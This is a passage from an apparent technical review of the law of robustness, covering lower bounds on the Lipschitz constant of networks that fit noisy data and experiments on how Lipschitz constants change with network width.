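Wu and colleagues dropped isoperimetry and allowed any distribution of inputs within the unit ball, in any norm. Their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is of order $\eta\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor of $\sqrt d$. That factor comes from isoperimetry, under which the values of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ concentrate in a band of width about $L/\sqrt d$ around its mean. For arbitrary data, we know only that the function varies by at most $2L$ across the ball. For example, if half the inputs sit at each of two opposite points on the unit sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can equal $1$ at one point and $-1$ at the other.

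They infer that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on real data, and point out that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. This supports only the claim that the factor $d$ isn't guaranteed to be necessary, because a weaker lower bound doesn't show that a small smooth network exists for any particular dataset.

They also write that their bound confirms the two-layer conjecture for networks with bounded weights. But the conjecture is stated in terms of the number of hidden units $m$. With $md$ parameters, their bound is $\sqrt{n/(md)}$, which is smaller than the conjectured bound by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

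Another of their theorems gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Any function that fits $n$ noisy examples below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of $\eta\,n^{1/d}$, because $n$ points in a bounded space can't all be far apart. Wu and colleagues call this a curse of big data and suggest that removing training examples may sometimes help. The effect is negligible for images, since $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 even with the 28 dimensions that Prach and Lampert estimated. In Prach and Lampert's experiments, certified accuracy also rose with more data.

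Peter's four extensions relax the original assumptions one at a time:

- The inputs may have heavier tails than a Gaussian. The rate is unchanged, but the theorem applies only if $Q$ is at most $61n$. On CIFAR-10 that allows fewer than 800,000 parameters, so this version cannot show that a smooth fit needs $nd$ of them.
- In a mixture of clusters, the average of the clusters' isoperimetry constants replaces the worst one. If nine equally common clusters have a constant of 1 and a tenth has 100, the bound is three times stronger than before.
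- The function may have several outputs, as a classifier does. The Euclidean bound loses a factor of $\sqrt K$ for $K$ outputs, or 3.2 for ten classes, and it loses nothing if the noise doesn't depend on the input.
- Successive inputs may depend on one another, as in a Markov chain, where each input depends only on the one before it. The rate again stays the same.

### From training error to new images

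The law relates training fit to the global Lipschitz constant, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke assume that a small robust test error should go with a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant, and they call the link between the three a "fantastic open problem".

Isoperimetry complicates that link. With $L=1$, $c=1$ and $d=3072$, at least 95% of new inputs from the same distribution give outputs within 0.05 of the mean. A function with 154 million parameters that fits random labels this smoothly therefore gives almost the same output for nearly all new inputs. The sum of cones is an example, since it is zero away from the training points. If the data come from a mixture of clusters, such a function can still tell the clusters apart, but within each cluster it only memorises the training labels.

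In February 2026, More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, derived a direct consequence for robust generalisation. Let $\hat R$ be the training error without perturbations, and let the attacker move each input by up to $\rho$. The robust training error is then at most $(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho)^2$, because the output changes by at most $L\rho$. No function can have a test error below $\sigma^2$. The gap between robust test and training error is therefore at least

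$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\rho\big)^2 .$$

For a perfect fit with $\sigma^2=0.128$, $L=1$ and $\rho=0.14$, the gap is at least 0.108. This lower bound grows as the function gets smoother, because a smooth function that has memorised a wrong label is also wrong everywhere near that example. The parameters needed for smooth memorisation thus don't make the network robust on new images.

More and colleagues then used the gap to bound $L$ from below. Over all smooth functions, their bound has order $n^{1/d}$, the same as that of Wu and colleagues. For functions with a small robust test loss, the bound also depends on $\rho$ and gets weaker as $\rho$ grows. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, which More and colleagues say would enter only with an extra assumption such as isoperimetry.

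For classifiers, the law also inherits the dependence of $L$ on the scale of the scores. To avoid this, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, measure robustness by the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite family of $N$ two-class classifiers with $p=\log N\ge n$, and a classifier whose training error is $\eta$ below the best test error in the family. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the classifiers, its expected distance to the boundary is at most of the order of

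$$\frac1\eta\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\,,$$

or of $\sqrt{\log(1/\eta)/d}$ if that is larger. An expected distance of order 1 therefore needs $p$ to be about $nd$, as in the original law. The units matter here too. With $p=n$ and the constants left out, the limit is $1/\sqrt d$, which for CIFAR-10 corresponds to about 0.25 in pixel units, already more than the usual radius of 36/255.

The version for networks with continuous weights needs a stronger measure than distance to the decision boundary, because a tiny change in the weights can flip the sign of a score that is close to zero everywhere. It uses the average of the score's absolute value divided by its Lipschitz constant, which is essentially the average certified radius.

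### What happens as networks get wider

The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant but doesn't establish whether training comes near it. In a 2023 analysis by Bombari and co-workers, cited in Peter's survey of related work, a simple random features model stays non-robust however many parameters it has, while a model based on the linearised behaviour of very wide networks becomes robust once $p$ reaches the order of $nd$.

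Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, measured how the Lipschitz constant of trained networks changes with width. They trained convolutional networks and 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomised and without weight decay or batch normalisation. As width increases, the test error falls, peaks near the interpolation threshold (the smallest width at which the network fits every training label), and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

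Gamba and colleagues bounded the global Lipschitz constant from below with the root-mean-square Jacobian norm at the training images, and from above with the layer-wise product. Both bounds also rose with width up to the threshold and fell beyond it. The Jacobian norms followed the same pattern on test images and random noise, and in vision transformers on their training images.

With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the residual networks reached the threshold at a base width of 5, compared with 64 in the standard design. The standard network has about 11 million parameters, and the count grows roughly with the square of the width, so the threshold lies near 70,000 parameters, or a little over one per training image. From there to the standard width, the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls by a factor of about 13. All of these networks have far fewer than $nd$ (154 million) parameters,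 so Lipschitz constants start to fall long before a network reaches that size.

The law doesn't apply below the threshold if the network doesn't fit the noisy labels, and the Lipschitz constant rises as larger networks fit more of them. Above the threshold, the measurements agree with the law but don't test it directly. The law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient. The product bound can be far above the true Lipschitz constant.

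Training speed may explain the decline. Networks near the threshold fitted the labels only after long training, and their Lipschitz constants rose throughout. Wide networks fitted the labels in fewer epochs, and the weights in most of their layers ended closer to their starting values. Networks start out nearly flat, so Gamba and colleagues suggest that a short path to a fit leaves the function smooth.

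Khromov and Singh found the same double descent in both their upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, in networks trained without regularisation. They also tracked these bounds during training on MNIST1D, a small set of one-dimensional signals. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, the largest Jacobian norm at the training examples grew 63-fold and the product bound grew 66-fold. With 65,536 units, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold.

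Von Berg and colleagues instead measured the distance to the decision boundary, using attacks of increasing size. Their networks had four or eight hidden layers of up to 2,048 units and reached at least 99% training accuracy on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The average distance increased with width and then levelled off. It also increased with width in networks with step-function activations, which have no finite Lipschitz constant. The widest eight-layer CIFAR-10 network has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of $nd$. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.
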